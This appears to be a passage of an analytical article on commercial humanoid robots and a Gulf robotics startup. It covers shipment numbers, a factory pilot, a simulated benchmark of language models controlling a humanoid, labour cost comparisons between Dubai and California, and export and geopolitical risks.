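The firms probably differ over what counts as a humanoid, but all three sets of figures imply that manufacturers shipped only about 5,000 in the first half of 2025. Even on the highest forecast, there would probably be fewer than 100,000 humanoids worldwide at the end of 2026. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, mostly simpler machines with little autonomy.

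Shipment figures don't measure how many robots are put to work. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of the volume, which would be over 13,000 robots in six months. But commercial uses can include reception and entertainment. When Lootah Robotics opened a humanoid showroom in Dubai, five of its robots gave presentations, danced and played football with children.

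Agility already has humanoids working for the car parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO, Toyota's Canadian factories and the online retailer Mercado Libre. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. These robots work in industry and logistics, where the employer can arrange the workplace around them.

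Abu Sheikh is therefore right if he means humanoids that do ordinary work without much help, though he will soon need to replace "very few" with a number. Agility also has more than $300 million in orders for its next robot. SVDaily reports that these orders cover several years and depend on contractual milestones, which is more detail than CNTXT AI has disclosed about its AED 1 billion in committed revenue.

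#### The Mercedes-Benz test

The best-known recent result comes from Google DeepMind, which announced its robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, used the model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts, placed them in trays in the order each car needed, and corrected gaps by itself. DeepMind reported 96% success and called the test a pilot.

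Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved a lot with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. CNTXT AI hopes to make the same kind of move from Milpitas to the Gulf.

Neither Infobae nor UA.News gives the number of trials or explains whether a success was one bracket or a whole tray. If it was one bracket, the robot would get a tray of ten right only about two times in three, unless it caught its own mistakes. At one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 errors in an eight-hour shift. Rivière and Denain, who interviewed roboticists, put the reliability of robots already used commercially in warehouses at over 99%. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult.

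Success also depends heavily on the task. Google DeepMind (2026) announced an earlier model in July that could control Apollo 2's whole body, for example to walk to a table and pick up a watering can. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists its results on Apollo with five-fingered hands:

| Task | Success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
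| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or opening a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The rubbish bag and dustpan tasks are the hotel work in this list. DeepMind says the November model's success rate is 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions', depending on the task. Even if the dustpan success rate doubled, the robot would still fail at that task more than a third of the time.

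#### A humanoid in simulation

On 25 November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published the simulated test in which GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts. Nine general-purpose language models each controlled a virtual Unitree G1 humanoid by writing code, while separate software kept the robot balanced. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks, five times per task, and kept only its notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

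All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. Laurente-Ticong reports that none got any laundry into a washing machine, and that together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher attempts. They could move a box onto a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once despite a warning that it was fragile.

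The test used language models rather than policies trained on robot data, so it doesn't show what the best specialised systems can do. In another benchmark, RoboDojo, specialised models were better at precise handling, while GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks that needed general knowledge. Still, the pattern agrees with the rest of the evidence that robots can now find their way around a building much more reliably than they can handle the objects in it. Handling is the skill CNTXT AI's recordings are meant to teach.

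### Is the Gulf a good place to put robots to work?

Abu Sheikh's case for the Gulf rests partly on its hotels, warehouses and data centres being like those in the US and Europe. If so, a robot that works in a Dubai warehouse should be easier to sell in Rotterdam. The argument is strongest for warehouses. Rivière and Denain found robots picking goods commercially in warehouses, but household tasks, which are the closest to hotel work, were mostly still in the lab. They warn against assuming that a robot can cope with new places unless someone has demonstrated that it can. Their report dates from February 2026, and robots have improved since.

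He also has a point about supportive governments. Dubai launched a robotics programme in 2022 and wants 200,000 robots of all kinds in use by 2032, which should make permits and test sites easier to get. This support also attracts competitors. Lootah Robotics already sells, rents, programs and maintains robots in Dubai, and Mangobot, another Emirati company, specialises in deploying them.

#### The problem of cheap labour

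Robots are hard to sell in the Gulf because of the same large blue-collar workforce that makes it a good place to record work. The figures in the following comparison are invented, except for the robot's price and speed. IDC's totals imply an average price of about $30,000 (110,000 dirhams), or about 3,000 dirhams a month over three years. Maintenance and software add another 3,000 a month in this example.

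A laundry worker in Dubai costs the hotel 2,500 dirhams a month, including housing and visa, or about 12 dirhams an hour. A worker in California costs $20 an hour, about 73 dirhams. Either can fold ten stacks of towels an hour. The robot is four times slower, like a package-sorting humanoid that Rivière and Denain describe. But it runs 20 hours a day, so it folds 1,500 stacks a month. It fails on 4% of them, and a worker spends ten minutes fixing each failure.

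| | Dubai | California |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, maintenance and software, per month | AED 6,000 | AED 6,000 |
| Workers' time on 60 failures, per month | AED 120 | AED 730 |
| Robot's cost per stack | AED 4.10 | AED 4.50 |
| Worker's cost per stack | AED 1.20 | AED 7.30 |

The same robot that saves money in California costs more than three times as much as a worker in Dubai. To break even there, it would have to be much cheaper or work nearly as fast as a person. Hotels might still want one for night shifts or publicity, and a robot could make sense sooner for dangerous work or work in extreme heat.

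If someone has to watch a pilot robot for all 600 hours it runs in a month, the supervision costs about 7,200 dirhams in Dubai and 43,800 in California. So CNTXT AI has a good reason to run pilots in the Gulf, where mistakes and supervision cost less, even if its clients later sell most of their robots elsewhere.

#### Export rules and the conflict with Iran

US export rules are a bigger problem for Gulf data centres than for robots. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts that President Trump withdrew the Biden administration's framework for controlling AI chip exports in May 2025. Under an agreement announced during his Gulf trip that month, G42 was to receive large numbers of Nvidia chips. A year later the US had approved only a fraction of them and none had arrived, said Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh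 Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). In the autumn, G42 was still seeking a long-term supply of chips, according to EnterpriseAM.

A robot's onboard computer is far less powerful than a data centre, so it is less likely to need an export licence, though the exporter would also have to check whether the sensors need one. The chip shortage could still affect robots that depend on the cloud. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, which delays its commands, and the delay would generally be longer if the nearest suitable server were in another region.

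The conflict with Iran is harder to plan around. Adamson said Iran had targeted data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and a G42 executive said the conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE, according to Semafor. CNTXT AI can move much of its recording elsewhere because its contributors live in more than 20 countries. But a robot in a Dubai hotel laundry needs engineers nearby to repair it and enough hotel guests to keep the laundry busy.
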